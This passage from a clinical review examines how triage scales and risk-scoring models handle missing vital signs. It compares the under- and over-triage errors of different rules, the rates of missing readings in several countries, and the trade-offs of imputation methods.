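*LLMs Anchor on Chief Complaint and Fail to Integrate Evidence* (2026) includes a version of the ESI written as instructions that language models must follow exactly. It keeps the four steps but changes how vital signs enter the decision. After counting the resources each patient needs, the model checks vital signs only for those who need two or more and assigns the rest to level 4 or 5. As in older versions of the ESI, a fast heart rate at this stage doesn't change the level of a patient who seems to need only a throat swab.

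The check starts from level 3 and raises the patient to level 2 if any vital sign is in the danger zone. It has no instruction for a missing value, so a patient with no recorded vital signs stays at level 3, just like a patient whose vital signs are all normal. A model could therefore follow the rule correctly and still give false reassurance.

Leaving a patient at level 3 is justified only if every reading is normal, and a record may show no abnormal readings just because some are missing. A safer instruction would confirm level 3 only when the record contains a heart rate, a respiratory rate and an oxygen saturation, all within the limits for the patient's age.

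The rewritten rules also remove some of the nurse's discretion. The Emergency Nurses Association gives the example of a 34-year-old with abdominal pain and vomiting whose heart rate is 102, just over the adult limit of 100. Her other readings are unremarkable, and the recommended decision is to keep her at level 3. An automatic upgrade for any reading over the limit would put her at level 2. The same rules can therefore over-triage a patient with a slightly high reading and under-triage one with no readings.

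### The Manchester system

The Manchester Triage System uses a flowchart for each kind of complaint. The chart lists danger signs by urgency, and the nurse works down from the most urgent. An adult with a very high temperature normally belongs in the second most urgent of the five categories, and one with a moderately high temperature in the third.

If nobody has taken the temperature, the outcome depends on what counts as ruling out a sign. If a nurse must check for "very hot" before moving past it, the patient stays in the higher category until someone takes the temperature, whereas if an unchecked sign counts as absent, the patient moves down. The first reading fits the top-down design better, because triage starts at the top to exclude the worst possibilities. Software tends to follow the second, because a test such as "is the temperature at least 41°C?" commonly returns false when the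 field is empty. A program based on the Manchester system therefore needs three possible answers for each sign: present, absent and not yet checked.

A nurse can often make a reasonable judgement without an exact measurement, for instance by feeling the patient's skin. The record should then show that the judgement was based on touch.

### Children and missing blood pressure

Blood pressure is hard to measure in a frightened toddler. For children, the Emergency Nurses Association asks nurses to attempt a full set of vital signs at triage, which allows for some failed measurements. Point D sets limits for heart rate and respiratory rate by age group but none for blood pressure, so a nurse can complete it without a blood pressure reading.

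The association's example is a 15-month-old with diarrhoea and a poor appetite, sitting quietly on the mother's lap. The child looks like a level 3. However, the heart rate is 158, above the limit of 140 for that age, and the respiratory rate is 42, above the limit of 40, so the child moves to level 2. The blood pressure, 86/50 mmHg, does not affect the decision.

The Brighton paediatric early warning score leaves out blood pressure, so a missing blood pressure does not affect it. The Bedside Paediatric Early Warning System includes systolic pressure, so a program that gives a blank zero points can make the total too low. Even when blood pressure is recorded, a normal value is little reassurance, because children in shock often maintain theirs until very late. A missing heart rate or respiratory rate usually matters more than a missing blood pressure.

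Temperature matters most in young babies. The association recommends at least level 2 for any newborn up to 28 days old with a temperature above 38°C. Its advice for babies between one and three months old is inconsistent. It tells nurses to "consider" level 2 in its algorithm, but recommends at least level 2 up to 90 days in its chapter on vital signs. A program's designer has to choose one of these rules, and neither can be applied without a temperature reading.

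### How NEWS2 studies handled gaps

Researchers testing NEWS2 on past records face the same problem, and how they handle it affects how well the score appears to work. Engebretsen and colleagues studied seriously ill medical patients who came to an Oslo emergency department in 2015 and 2016. They included 1,586 of 2,720 eligible patients and excluded many of the others because of missing vital signs. Most of the incomplete records lacked only one component of the score, usually the coma score, respiratory rate or temperature.

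Engebretsen and colleagues also list how nine earlier studies of NEWS or NEWS2 dealt with missing values. Two replaced them with normal values, four used multiple imputation and three excluded the patients who had them. They warn that any of these methods can bias the results, and that the bias differs between methods.

Setting missing values to normal makes some total scores too low. Some patients whose true score is 7 are given a 4, and when some of them die, low scores look more dangerous than they are. A researcher who chooses a threshold from these data may set it too low for hospitals that measure everything. The method's one advantage is that if a program will also count missing values as normal, the study shows how that program would perform, including its errors.

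Excluding incomplete records avoids invented values but may leave an unusual group of patients. In the SOFA-2 data, patients with complete records were about twice as likely to die as the whole group. The Oslo researchers found no significant differences in age, sex, other illnesses or critical care between the patients they included and those they excluded. This is reassuring, but the missing respiratory rates may still have differed from the recorded ones. The comparison also doesn't show how NEWS2 performs on incomplete records, which made up a large share of the Oslo data.

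Multiple imputation keeps every patient and does not assume that those with missing readings are healthy. But its estimates will look too healthy if readings fail mostly in the sickest patients, as in the earlier example of the blood pressure cuff. Pimentel and colleagues used this method when they compared NEWS and NEWS2, so their findings describe scores calculated with estimates in place of missing values, whereas a nurse at the bedside has only the recorded values.

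### Totals and single danger signs

Engebretsen and colleagues also compared NEWS2 with their hospital's own criteria, which trigger a team call if any one vital sign is extreme, such as a respiratory rate below 8 or above 40, an oxygen saturation below 85% or a systolic pressure below 90 mmHg. If the respiratory rate is missing, the hospital can't apply that criterion, but the others still work. With NEWS2, the same gap can lower the total score and so affect whether the patient reaches any of the thresholds.

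None of the NEWS2 thresholds tested was significantly better than the simpler single-sign criteria at predicting which patients would need critical care in the emergency department. A score above 4 had a stronger link with admission to intensive care, and the researchers suggest considering it as an additional trigger. All the patients in this comparison had complete vital signs, so the study does not test whether single-sign criteria are safer when readings are missing. Those criteria would miss a patient with several moderately abnormal readings, the kind of patient an early warning score is meant to find.

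### Rules and their likely errors

The errors in this table assume that staff or software apply each rule as described and do nothing else about the gap.

| Rule | Assumption about the gap | Likely direction of error |
|---|---|---|
| NEWS2, no equipment | None; staff mark the total as incomplete | Under-triage if they keep the usual thresholds |
| NEWS2, unobtainable reading | The patient may be critically ill | Over-triage, for example of patients with cold hands |
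| NEWS2 and ESI, confusion of unknown onset | The confusion is new | Over-triage of patients with long-standing confusion |
| NEWS2, carbon dioxide retention unknown | The patient does not retain it | Either direction, depending on the saturation and oxygen treatment |
| SOFA and SOFA-2, missing organ component | The organ is working normally | Score too low |
| SOFA-2, no arterial blood test | A pulse oximeter reading is an adequate substitute | Either direction, usually smaller than with a zero |
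| APACHE, missing measurement | The value is normal | Score too low |
| qSOFA, adding up recorded points only | The patient does not meet the missing criterion | Under-triage |
| ESI version 5 | None; the nurse measures first unless the patient is in extremis | Under-triage if staff skip the measurement |
| ESI instructions for language models | The missing value is outside the danger zone | Under-triage |
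| Manchester, unchecked sign counted as absent | The danger sign is absent | Under-triage |
| Manchester, unchecked sign not ruled out | The danger sign may be present | Over-triage until someone checks |
| Bedside Paediatric Early Warning System, blank blood pressure counted as zero | The blood pressure is normal | Under-triage |

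## Judging what a missing vital sign says about the patient

Some of these rules treat patients with a missing value as if they were well, and others as if they might be critically ill. Either approach can be right, depending on which vital sign is missing, the setting, the patient's age and, most importantly, whether anyone tried to take the reading.

### How often each sign is missing

Respiratory rate is usually the vital sign that staff record least often, but the pattern varies greatly between places. Candel, de Groot and colleagues (2022), in *The prediction of 24-h mortality by the respiratory rate and oxygenation index*, analysed records of 315,950 adults who came to four Dutch emergency departments. They excluded the 22.4% who had at least four vital signs missing. Of the remaining patients, 19.7% had no respiratory rate recorded and 12.4% had no temperature, but only 2.5% lacked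 an oxygen saturation and 1.5% a blood pressure. These figures understate how much was missing, because the exclusion removed the least complete records. If nearly all the excluded patients also lacked a respiratory rate, as seems likely, it was missing for about 38% of all patients.

Danish ambulance crews left fewer gaps. In *Critically deviating vital signs among patients with non-specific diagnoses*, Sørensen, Søvsø and colleagues (2023) found that 10% of patients had no recorded respiratory rate and 4–5% lacked each of the other signs. They excluded temperature because Danish crews rarely take it. Other ambulance services record much less. *Tele-EMS physicians improve life-threatening conditions during prehospital emergency missions* reports a respiratory rate in only 49% of records from missions where a doctor advised the crew remotely, and cites earlier studies in which the rate was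 adequately recorded in 10–40% of cases.

*A Novel ED Triage Framework Using Conditional Imputation, Multi-Scale Semantic Learning*, by Xiao, Zhang and colleagues, used 161,196 records from a Beijing emergency department, dated June 2020 to June 2022. Nearly all the records included a temperature, probably because staff were screening for fever during the Covid-19 pandemic, but almost none included a respiratory rate. Blood pressure, pulse and oxygen saturation were each missing in about 46% of records, which suggests that staff took either all three or none.

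The largest gaps come from Pakistan. *How vital are the vital signs?* (Mehmood, He and colleagues, 2015) covered 259,288 patients over 12 at seven large emergency departments in 2010 and 2011. About 65% had no vital sign recorded at any point in their visit. Only one of the hospitals had a formal triage system, and the rest saw patients in order of arrival.

Two studies also use data from trauma registries. *Injury severity bias in missing prehospital vital signs* (2024) covers 3,528 adults whom paramedics brought to a trauma centre in Toronto. *The association between age and vital signs documentation of trauma patients* (Shinohara, Muguruma and colleagues, 2022) covers 75,777 severely injured people in Japan, most of them adults.

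Percentage of patients with each sign missing:

| Setting | Respiratory rate | Oxygen saturation | Blood pressure | Temperature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch emergency departments, worst records excluded (Candel and colleagues) | 19.7 | 2.5 | 1.5 | 12.4 |
| Danish ambulances (Sørensen and colleagues) | 10 | 4–5 | 4–5 | Rarely taken |
| Beijing emergency department (Xiao and colleagues) | 99.88 | 45.70 | 45.67 | 0.29 |
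| Pakistani emergency departments (Mehmood and colleagues) | 89.0 | 95.2 | 80.1 | 76.4 |
| Toronto, ambulance readings (*Injury severity bias in missing prehospital vital signs*) | About 20 | 23.6 | About 20 | Not studied |
| Japan, ambulance readings, injured adults (Shinohara and colleagues) | 17 | Not in the dataset | 16 | Not in the dataset |

The same missing vital sign can mean different things in different hospitals. In the Beijing department, you can infer almost nothing about a patient from a missing respiratory rate, because hardly any patients there have one recorded. Temperature is rarely missing there, so when it is, someone should ask why.

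Seriously ill patients can also have missing vital signs. *Discrimination of the National Early Warning Score* began with 4,214 emergency patients who had a confirmed heart attack, a clot in the lungs, a torn or bulging aorta, or a similar emergency. Of these, 1,046 lacked at least one of the vital signs needed for the score. Other hospitals miss far fewer readings. In *Development and internal validation of triage-stage prediction models for short-term critical outcomes*, 1.59% of patients kept for observation or hospital care had no systolic pressure recorded.

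### Respiratory rate

At most triage desks, staff count breaths themselves, which takes up to a minute. The Rwandan staff described earlier sometimes skipped the count when they saw no trouble with breathing. Candel and colleagues describe a similar habit in the Netherlands, where nurses often record a respiratory rate only for patients they consider critically ill. A missing rate is therefore some evidence that the nurse was not worried, but it is weak evidence that the patient was well, because one purpose of the count is to catch patients who look better than they are.

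Attempts to count a patient's breaths seldom fail outright. They can fail because a toddler cries or an adult talks throughout, or because a thick coat hides shallow breathing. But if a nurse looks at a bare chest and sees no movement, the patient may have stopped breathing, and occasional gasps can be a sign of cardiac arrest. In such cases, staff should record what they saw rather than leave the field blank.

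A missing respiratory rate can hide illnesses such as pneumonia, sepsis and a clot in the lungs. Diabetic ketoacidosis is easier to miss because the lungs are healthy. A lack of insulin makes the blood acidic, and the patient breathes fast and deeply to get rid of carbon dioxide. The oxygen saturation may be 99%, so a program with every reading except the respiratory rate could detect little wrong. In an opioid overdose, the patient breathes too slowly, but the saturation can stay normal for some time if the ambulance crew has given oxygen.

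In the Dutch data, the median respiratory rate was 21 breaths per minute among patients who died within 24 hours and 16 among those who survived. About a quarter of those who died had a rate of 17 or below, so measuring respiratory rate would not have identified all of them.

Even the vital sign that matters most for a patient's complaint can be missing from the record. Mehmood and colleagues found that, of 8,548 patients who came in short of breath, only 16.8% had a recorded respiratory rate and 7.2% a recorded oxygen saturation. Those hospitals were short of equipment and staff, but the Swedish hospital described earlier also had gaps, so the problem isn't confined to poor countries.

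### Oxygen saturation

An oximeter usually gives a reading within a minute, so where staff have one, a missing oxygen saturation often means they saw no need to measure it. *In-hospital mortality risk stratification in children aged under 5 years with pneumonia* pools many studies of children in hospital. In two of these studies, 55.5% and 26.0% of saturations were missing. Most of the missing measurements were in children whose only sign of pneumonia was fast breathing, for whom staff do not routinely use an oximeter. Children without a reading died about as often as children with one.

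An attempted reading can fail because of the patient's condition. An oximeter shines red and infrared light through the skin and measures the part of the absorption that rises and falls with each heartbeat. When the body is short of blood or the circulation is failing, vessels in the hands and feet tighten to keep blood flowing to the heart and brain. The pulse in the finger may then be too weak for the oximeter to detect, even if the blood is carrying enough oxygen.

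Taha, Malik and colleagues (2025), in *Inconsistent Pulse Oximetry Signal in Multiple Sites as an Early Indicator*, describe a 68-year-old man with a perforated ulcer and sepsis. Staff could not get an oximeter reading from his ear, finger or forehead, although he had already received three litres of fluid. His heart stopped as they anaesthetised him and restarted after two minutes of resuscitation. He recovered. Taha and colleagues think the failed readings were a warning that he still needed fluid. They may be right, but his confusion and his low blood pressure on arrival were also warnings.

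Much stronger evidence comes from a study of 3,848 babies aged 3 to 11 months with suspected pneumonia at three outpatient clinics in Bangladesh (McCollum, Ahmed and colleagues, 2023, *Risk and accuracy of outpatient-identified hypoxaemia for death among suspected child pneumonia*). Doctors trained for the study tried to measure every baby's oxygen saturation with a probe wrapped around the big toe. The researchers excluded children for whom nobody had made an attempt, so every missing reading is one that doctors tried and failed to get.

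| Result of the attempt | Babies | Deaths within two weeks | Adjusted risk of death compared with 94–100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 94–100% | 3,373 | 12 (0.4%) | 1 |
| 90–93% | 306 | 5 (1.6%) | 4.3 times (95% interval 1.5 to 11.8) |
| Below 90% | 102 | 4 (3.9%) | 10.3 times (3.2 to 32.3) |
| No reading | 67 | 3 (4.5%) | 11.4 times (3.1 to 41.4) |

A failed reading was about as bad a sign as an oxygen saturation below 90%, the level at which the World Health Organization (WHO) advises sending a child to hospital. The analysis adjusted for the WHO's other signs of severe illness, so babies who already met the criteria for referral don't fully explain the result. But the estimate is based on three deaths, and one fewer would have cut it by about a third. It is consistent with the Royal College of Physicians' rule on unobtainable readings in adults, though data from babies can't confirm that rule.

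Failed readings also have harmless causes, especially in small children. *Usability Testing of a Reusable Pulse Oximeter Probe Developed for Health-Care Workers* found that a successful reading took a median of 26 seconds in calm children and 65.5 seconds in crying ones. About half of newborns had a reading within a minute, compared with 85% of the oldest group. A nurse who gives up on a crying baby after 30 seconds has learned little about the baby's circulation. The Bangladeshi doctors had regular training and support, so their failed readings may have been more informative about the patient than those of a hurried triage nurse.

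When nobody has tried to take a reading, the main danger is a low oxygen level that isn't obvious from the patient's appearance. Of the 102 Bangladeshi babies with a saturation below 90%, 90 did not meet the WHO's criteria for severe illness on examination alone. Without an oximeter, the clinics would have had no reason under those criteria to send these 90 to hospital. In adults, pneumonia, heart failure and a clot in the lungs can all lower the saturation before the patient looks very unwell.

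### Blood pressure

Adults in hospital usually have a blood pressure reading, because an automatic cuff takes it while the nurse does something else. Staff skip it for minor injuries, when both arms are hurt, when the right size of cuff isn't available, or when the patient needs immediate treatment.

An automatic cuff senses small pulsations in the artery as it deflates. It finds the average pressure from the point where the pulsations are strongest, then estimates the systolic and diastolic pressures with a formula that the manufacturer usually keeps secret. In shock, when the circulation cannot supply the organs, the pulsations are weak. Meidert, Dolch and colleagues (2020) point out in *Oscillometric versus invasive blood pressure measurement in patients with shock* that manufacturers often developed these formulas on people with normal blood pressure.

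A blood pressure cuff that cannot get a reading may mean that the patient is in shock, but the direct evidence is thin. *Non-invasive versus arterial pressure monitoring in the pre-hospital critical care environment* (Perera, Raitt and colleagues, 2024) compared cuffs with sensors inside the artery in 221 patients of a British air ambulance. The service's clinicians reported that cuffs tended to inflate repeatedly and then fail when the pressure was very low or very high, but the study could not check this because it included only successful readings. Movement, thick clothing and the wrong cuff size can also stop a cuff from working.

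The cuff may also give a wrong number. Meidert and colleagues studied 30 emergency patients in Germany whose average arterial pressure had fallen below 60 mmHg. In 64% of 75 paired readings, the cuff gave a value above 60, and on average it read 13 mmHg too high. Perera and colleagues also found that cuffs read too high when the pressure was low, although their low readings came from only five patients. Suppose a cuff fails twice and on the third attempt gives a systolic pressure of 104. The field is no longer empty, and the value scores 1 point on NEWS2, but the two failures are a good reason to doubt it. The program can take the failures into account if the record keeps them, as recommended earlier.

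According to *Automated alerts and intraoperative noninvasive blood pressure monitoring gaps*, some monitors do not clearly mark a displayed reading as out of date, which can also hide a missed measurement. Even under anaesthesia, where the standard is a reading every five minutes, gaps of ten minutes or more occur in 1.8% to 7.1% of cases.

A missing blood pressure can hide internal bleeding, sepsis, a failing heart or, in pregnancy, dangerously high pressure. It may hide bleeding less often than one would expect, because blood pressure falls late. Taha and colleagues note that the body can prevent a noticeable drop in systolic pressure until a patient has lost as much as 30% of their blood. The pulse usually rises earlier, so a missing blood pressure is more worrying in a patient with a pulse of 125 than in one with a pulse of 70. However, beta-blockers and some other heart drugs can keep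 the pulse slow in a patient who is bleeding.

### Temperature

Ambulance crews often leave out temperature because it rarely changes what they do on the way to hospital. Sørensen and colleagues cite a Portuguese study that gives this some support, since temperature did not add significantly to the prediction of death or intensive care. But that finding applies to patients as a group, and a fever can still determine the ESI level of a newborn or a patient on chemotherapy.

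Staff don't always take the temperature of patients who report a fever. In Pakistan, about 60% of the 31,554 patients who came in with fever had no temperature in their record. Staff may have taken the patient's word for it or felt their skin, but a program can't determine how high the temperature is from either.

A thermometer may also fail because the patient is too cold. Many clinical thermometers cannot display temperatures below roughly 32 to 34°C and show "Lo" or an error message instead. A nurse who takes this for a faulty device and leaves the field empty leaves the most important finding out of the record. It is unclear how often this happens at triage, and wax in the ear or a badly placed probe must cause many more failures than severe hypothermia does. The sensible response is to try a different thermometer, preferably one designed for low temperatures.

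Among the sickest patients, a missing temperature is at least as likely to have been low as to have been a fever. In the Dutch data, the median temperature was 36.5°C in patients who died within 24 hours and 36.8°C in those who survived. A quarter of those who died were at 35.8°C or below. Older people with sepsis may have no fever. People who have lain on the floor overnight after a fall, or who can't keep warm because of alcohol or drugs, are also at risk of a low temperature.

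### Why children have fewer readings

The 2022 Japanese study by Shinohara and colleagues shows how strongly age affects recording. All the patients had severe injuries, and the researchers excluded those in cardiac arrest. Ambulance crews recorded the following percentages:

| Age | Blood pressure | Pulse | Respiratory rate | All of these and consciousness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1 | 27 | 73 | 63 | 21 |
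| 1–5 | 62 | 83 | 73 | 51 |
| 6–11 | 83 | 87 | 82 | 73 |
| 12–17 | 83 | 88 | 83 | 75 |
| 18 and over | 84 | 88 | 83 | 76 |

A lack of equipment explains much of the gap in blood pressure readings. In a survey of 599 Japanese fire service headquarters, which run the ambulances, 86% had an oximeter sensor for children. Only 55% had a cuff for infants and preschool children, and 6% had one for newborns. Crews also see few badly injured children, so they get little practice. Recording improved over the ten years of the study in every age group except babies under one.

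*Is a lack of recorded prehospital blood pressure an indicator* (Guyther, 2024), a review of a related study, gives two more reasons why a child's blood pressure may be missing. The crew may be busy treating a severe injury, or the child's circulation may be too poor for the cuff to get a reading. A baby without a recorded blood pressure may therefore be critically ill, or may have travelled in an ambulance without a small enough cuff. Ambulances in Japan lack small cuffs often enough that a missing reading alone is weaker evidence of a baby's condition than of an adult's.

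### Studies in which gaps marked danger

Several studies have found that patients with missing vital signs die at higher rates. Sørensen and colleagues followed 41,539 ambulance patients aged 16 or over in northern Denmark and scored their first readings with a version of NEWS2 that left out temperature. Of these patients, 20.9% had entirely normal signs, 62.8% had at least one abnormal sign, and 16.3% had an incomplete set.

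After adjustment for age, sex and other illnesses, the odds of dying within 48 hours were 86.5 times as high for patients with incomplete vital signs as for those with normal ones (95% confidence interval 12.0 to 623.8). The odds ratio was 17 for patients with a score of 1 to 6 and 410 for those with a score of 7 or more.

The interval is so wide because hardly anyone in the comparison group died. Among patients who scored 7 or more, 7.0% died within 48 hours, so their odds of death were 0.07 ÷ 0.93, or about 0.075. Their odds ratio before adjustment was 651, so the odds for patients with normal signs were 0.075 ÷ 651, or about 1 in 8,650. There were 8,691 patients with normal signs, so one died. A second death, which could easily have happened by chance, would have roughly halved every ratio in the comparison.

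The same arithmetic gives about 66 deaths among the 6,766 patients with incomplete signs (1.0%) and about 180 among the 34,773 patients with complete signs, whether normal or abnormal (0.5%). Before any adjustment, patients with incomplete signs were therefore about twice as likely to die within 48 hours as patients with complete signs. This ratio is a better guide for triage than 86.5, which compares patients with incomplete signs to the healthiest fifth of the group.

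The Danish figures also apply only to patients who left hospital with a non-specific diagnosis, such as "chest pain, unspecified" or "observation for suspected disease". These patients made up roughly a third of those brought in by ambulance. The restriction excludes people with a sprained ankle or a simple fracture, because an injury is a specific diagnosis. Many of these people would have had missing signs and done well. The restriction may also include some patients who died before anyone found out what was wrong. More than half of those who died within 48 hours had the "observation" code. A triage nurse also cannot know which patients will end up without a clear diagnosis.

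Missing measurements are also associated with death among injured patients. *Lack of Emergency Medical Services Documentation Is Associated with Poor Patient Outcomes* (2010) used the records of 4,744 American trauma patients from 2002 to 2004. In 28.2% of cases, the crew had not recorded all the basic measurements at the scene. After adjustment for differences between patients, those with incomplete records had 2.15 times the odds of dying in hospital compared with those with complete records (confidence interval 1.13 to 4.10). The lower end of the interval is close to 1, so the true difference could be small.

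In Toronto, just over a quarter of the patients lacked at least one ambulance reading. The odds of a gap were 9.79 times as high for patients who died in the trauma bay, where the hospital's team first treats them, as for other patients. For all patients who died before leaving hospital, the ratio was 3.55. Crews would produce this pattern if they stopped measuring when a patient was close to death. Neither ratio adjusts for injury severity, however, and *Injury severity bias in missing prehospital vital signs* treats the gaps mainly as a sign of severe injury.

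*Association between blood pressure recording in prehospital setting and patient outcome* (2024), the study that Guyther reviewed, identified 1,798 injured children in Japan without an ambulance blood pressure and 9,187 with one. The researchers then paired children from the two groups who were similar in age, injury severity and other respects. Of the children without a reading, 4.3% died, compared with 1.1% of those with one. The odds ratio was 6.82, with an interval of 2.40 to 19.33. Matching makes this more persuasive than the Toronto figures, because the children in each pair had similar recorded injury severity. It cannot account for differences that aren't in the registry, such as how pale or limp a child looked to the crew.

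### Studies in which gaps marked milder illness

The Dutch registry shows the opposite. The 70,732 patients whom Candel and colleagues excluded for having at least four signs missing were younger than the rest and significantly less likely to need a hospital bed or to die. The researchers explain that Dutch staff often don't take vital signs from someone with a sprained ankle or a single broken bone. The registry did not follow patients after they went home, and the researchers assumed that none of those patients died within 24 hours. If staff missed a serious illness, sent the patient home without measuring anything, and the patient then died, the death would not appear in these figures. Such deaths are probably too rare to reverse the result, but they matter most in judging whether skipping the measurements was safe.

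Results can conflict even within one national registry. In *Evaluating age-based vital sign cutoffs for pediatric trauma*, Shinohara, Abe and colleagues (2025) used the same Japanese trauma registry as the two studies of ambulance readings, but looked at the first readings in the emergency department. Of the 1,790 children with missing vital signs, 7.9% had major trauma, compared with 11.0% of the 3,798 with complete readings. The children with missing vital signs were also younger and slightly less likely to die. The researchers excluded children in cardiac arrest, which removed many of those too ill to measure.

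Hospitals have small cuffs and more staff than an ambulance, so they will usually get a blood pressure from an injured child who is seriously ill. A missing blood pressure in the hospital record is therefore more likely to mean that the child seemed well. In the ambulance record, it may mean that a crew of three had to choose between taking a blood pressure and keeping the airway open.

### Why the direction changes

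Staff leave out measurements in both the most and the least ill patients. *Prehospital Early Warning Scores to Predict Mortality in Patients Using Ambulances*, another Danish study, explains that the crew may skip a reading because they are concentrating on keeping the patient alive or because they see no clinical need for it. It also cites research on children in which missing vital signs were associated with both mild and severe disease. The average risk in a group of patients with missing vital signs therefore depends on how many are mildly ill and how many are severely ill.

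A hypothetical example shows how a small change in the mix of patients can reverse what missing vital signs appear to indicate. Suppose that 0.7% of patients with complete vital signs die within 24 hours, as in the Dutch analysis. In one emergency department, 1,000 patients have no vital signs recorded. Of these, 990 have minor injuries and a 0.1% risk of death, and 10 went straight to the resuscitation room and have a 20% risk. About three of the 1,000 will die, or 0.3%, so missing vital signs appear to indicate a lower risk. In a second department, the split is 950 and 50. About 11 will die, or 1.1%, so missing vital signs appear to indicate a higher risk. Neither average matches any patient's risk, because each patient's risk is either 0.1% or 20%.

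Neither the Danish nor the Dutch result justifies a general rule that patients with missing vital signs are in danger, or that they are well. Trauma registries contain few patients with minor injuries, so they leave out most of the patients whose missing vital signs are harmless and keep most of those who are in danger. An ordinary emergency department sees many patients with minor injuries.

The number of missing signs doesn't reliably indicate how ill or injured a patient is, either. In the Netherlands, patients missing at least four signs were less ill than average. In a Toronto study, patients missing any of the four signs counted were more severely injured than the rest, and 69.1% of these patients were missing all four.

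Other information in the record can often separate the two kinds of patient. A 24-year-old who walks in with a cut finger and has no recorded vital signs is very probably in the first group. A 70-year-old who arrives by ambulance, has no recorded vital signs and responds only to pain belongs in the second. Patients in between, such as a 58-year-old with vague abdominal pain and no recorded blood pressure, are harder to classify. For them, knowing why the reading is missing is more useful than any average, and the Bangladeshi results suggest checking first whether someone tried to take it and failed.

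### What the associations cannot show about cause

None of these studies shows that leaving out a measurement kills patients, but it could. If nobody takes a patient's blood pressure, a drop may go unnoticed and treatment may start late. *Lack of Emergency Medical Services Documentation Is Associated with Poor Patient Outcomes* leans towards this view, calling missing readings a "deviation in care" and recommending that trauma services use them to pick cases for review. But the sickest patients also leave crews the least time to measure anything, and they would die more often even if their records were complete. Statistical adjustment can correct for this only to the extent that the registry captures how ill each patient was. The Japanese researchers matched children on their injuries, which doctors often know in full only after scans or surgery.

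A crew that records little may also differ from other crews in training or treatment. In Japan, a complete set of vital signs was more common when the ambulance carried a technician with advanced training. Some of the difference in deaths could therefore come from the care these technicians give, and a missing reading may only indicate that no such technician was present.

Many of the missing signs may have been measured but never entered in the registry. Japanese crews mostly write on paper, and hospital staff later copy the readings into the registry. Shinohara and colleagues could not tell whether the crew had failed to measure a sign or the hospital had failed to enter it. Ambulance reports that never reached the registry could also explain the large share of Toronto patients with all four signs missing. If staff are less careful with the paperwork after a patient dies, the death would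 cause the gap.

The cause matters less for predicting risk. A program that learns from missingness can use the association whether or not the omission did any harm, as long as staff keep omitting the same measurements for the same reasons. Those reasons can change quickly. If the Japanese fire services bought small cuffs for every ambulance, fewer babies would have no blood pressure reading, and a larger share of those would be too ill to measure.

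## Calculating a risk score with missing inputs

A statistical model turns a patient's data into a probability, such as the chance of dying or needing intensive care. Most of these models need a number for every input. If one is missing, the program can return no result, put in a substitute, or use a calculation that works without it. Each option rests on an assumption about the patients whose values are missing, and developers often pick the easiest option. *What Is Missing in Surgical Risk Stratification and Outcome Prediction* (2026), a review of models for surgical patients, found 93 studies that filled in missing values, most often with a simple summary such as the average, and 22 that left out incomplete records.

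### A worked example

Suppose a model has only one input, the respiratory rate, and uses this formula:

log-odds of deterioration = −5 + 0.15 × (respiratory rate − 16)

The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds. A program converts log-odds L into a probability with 1 ÷ (1 + e^−L). At 16 breaths a minute, the log-odds are −5 and the risk is 0.7%. At 30, the log-odds are −2.9 and the risk is 5.2%. The weights are invented, but many real models work this way, with more inputs adding to the same total.

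Suppose a patient's respiratory rate wasn't measured and, based on the rest of the record, rates of 16 and 30 breaths per minute are equally likely. The risk of deterioration is 0.7% at 16 and 5.2% at 30, so 2.9% of such patients will deteriorate. A program that fills in the mean rate of 23 calculates a risk of 1.9%, about a third too low.

The error arises because the risk curve gets steeper as the breathing rate rises. Going from 16 to 23 breaths adds 1.2 percentage points of risk, while going from 23 to 30 adds 3.3, so the average of the risks at 16 and 30 is well above the risk at 23. The curve starts to flatten once the risk passes 50%, but few patients at a triage desk are that ill, so for nearly everyone else, filling in the middle value makes the risk look too low. The error is also larger when the possible values are further apart. If the missing rate were either 20 or 26, the true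 average risk would be 2.1%, and filling in 23 would do little harm.

### Refusing to score

Withholding the score when an input is missing requires only the assumption that someone will take the measurement or judge the patient without it. Nijman, Groenhof and colleagues point out in *Real-time imputation of missing predictor values improved the application of prediction models* that many prediction models cannot be used in practice when values are missing, so the score is often withheld by default.

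Giving no score when an input is missing avoids a falsely low one, as long as staff don't take the lack of a score as good news. But when gaps are common, it leaves many patients without a score. By the estimate given earlier, about 38% of patients in the four Dutch emergency departments had no recorded respiratory rate, so a model that required one would give them no result. However, the missing score may prompt a nurse to count the patient's breaths.

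Many programs compromise by requiring a few inputs and filling in the rest.

### Normal-value imputation

Normal-value imputation replaces a missing vital sign with a healthy value. In the example, that value is 16, which gives a risk of 0.7%, less than a quarter of the true average.

This method assumes that staff did not take a measurement because there was nothing abnormal to find. In their study of laboratory data, Sun and colleagues at Duke University (2024) warn that the method works properly only when this is true. The assumption is reasonable for some blood tests. At Duke, doctors had measured lactate, which rises when tissues are short of oxygen, in 40% of the patients who later deteriorated and in 14% of the others.

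An uncounted respiratory rate is weaker evidence. Even if nine in ten uncounted patients were breathing at 16 breaths a minute and the tenth at 30, their average risk would be 1.1%, and a program that filled in 16 for all of them would still underestimate that risk by more than a third. Filling in a normal value works worst when a reading was unobtainable, because the patient's condition may have made the device fail.

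### Last observation carried forward

This method assumes that the patient has not changed since the last reading. If someone counted 18 breaths a minute four hours ago, the example model gives a risk of 0.9%. At a triage desk, the only earlier reading may come from the ambulance or from a visit last year, so a program needs the limits on the age of readings discussed earlier.

*Missing data imputation techniques for wireless continuous vital signs monitoring* tested five ways of filling gaps in surgical patients' vital signs. The researchers deleted stretches of 5 to 60 minutes from good recordings, filled them using each method and compared the results with the deleted data. Errors grew with the length of the gap and were proportionally largest for respiratory rate. Depending on the method and gap length, filling changed the early warning points for respiratory rate in 2–7% of simulations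 and for oxygen saturation in 2–8%, about as often upwards as downwards.

For the longest gaps, carrying the last value forward estimated a patient's two-hour average less accurately than leaving the gap out of the calculation. The most accurate method was to draw a straight line between the readings before and after the gap, but a triage program cannot do this because it doesn't have the later reading yet.

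The test was also easy, because the gaps lasted an hour at most and fell at random in recordings from working sensors. In practice, sensors may fail because a feverish patient is sweating or a confused one keeps moving.

### Filling in a mean or a predicted value

Mean filling replaces each missing value with the average of the recorded ones. It assumes that values are missing completely at random, so that the recorded values are typical of the missing ones, but often they aren't. If nurses mostly count the breaths of patients who worry them, as Candel and colleagues describe in the Netherlands, the average recorded respiratory rate is too high for the patients they skip. That error partly offsets the one caused by the shape of the curve, but the two can't be relied on to cancel.

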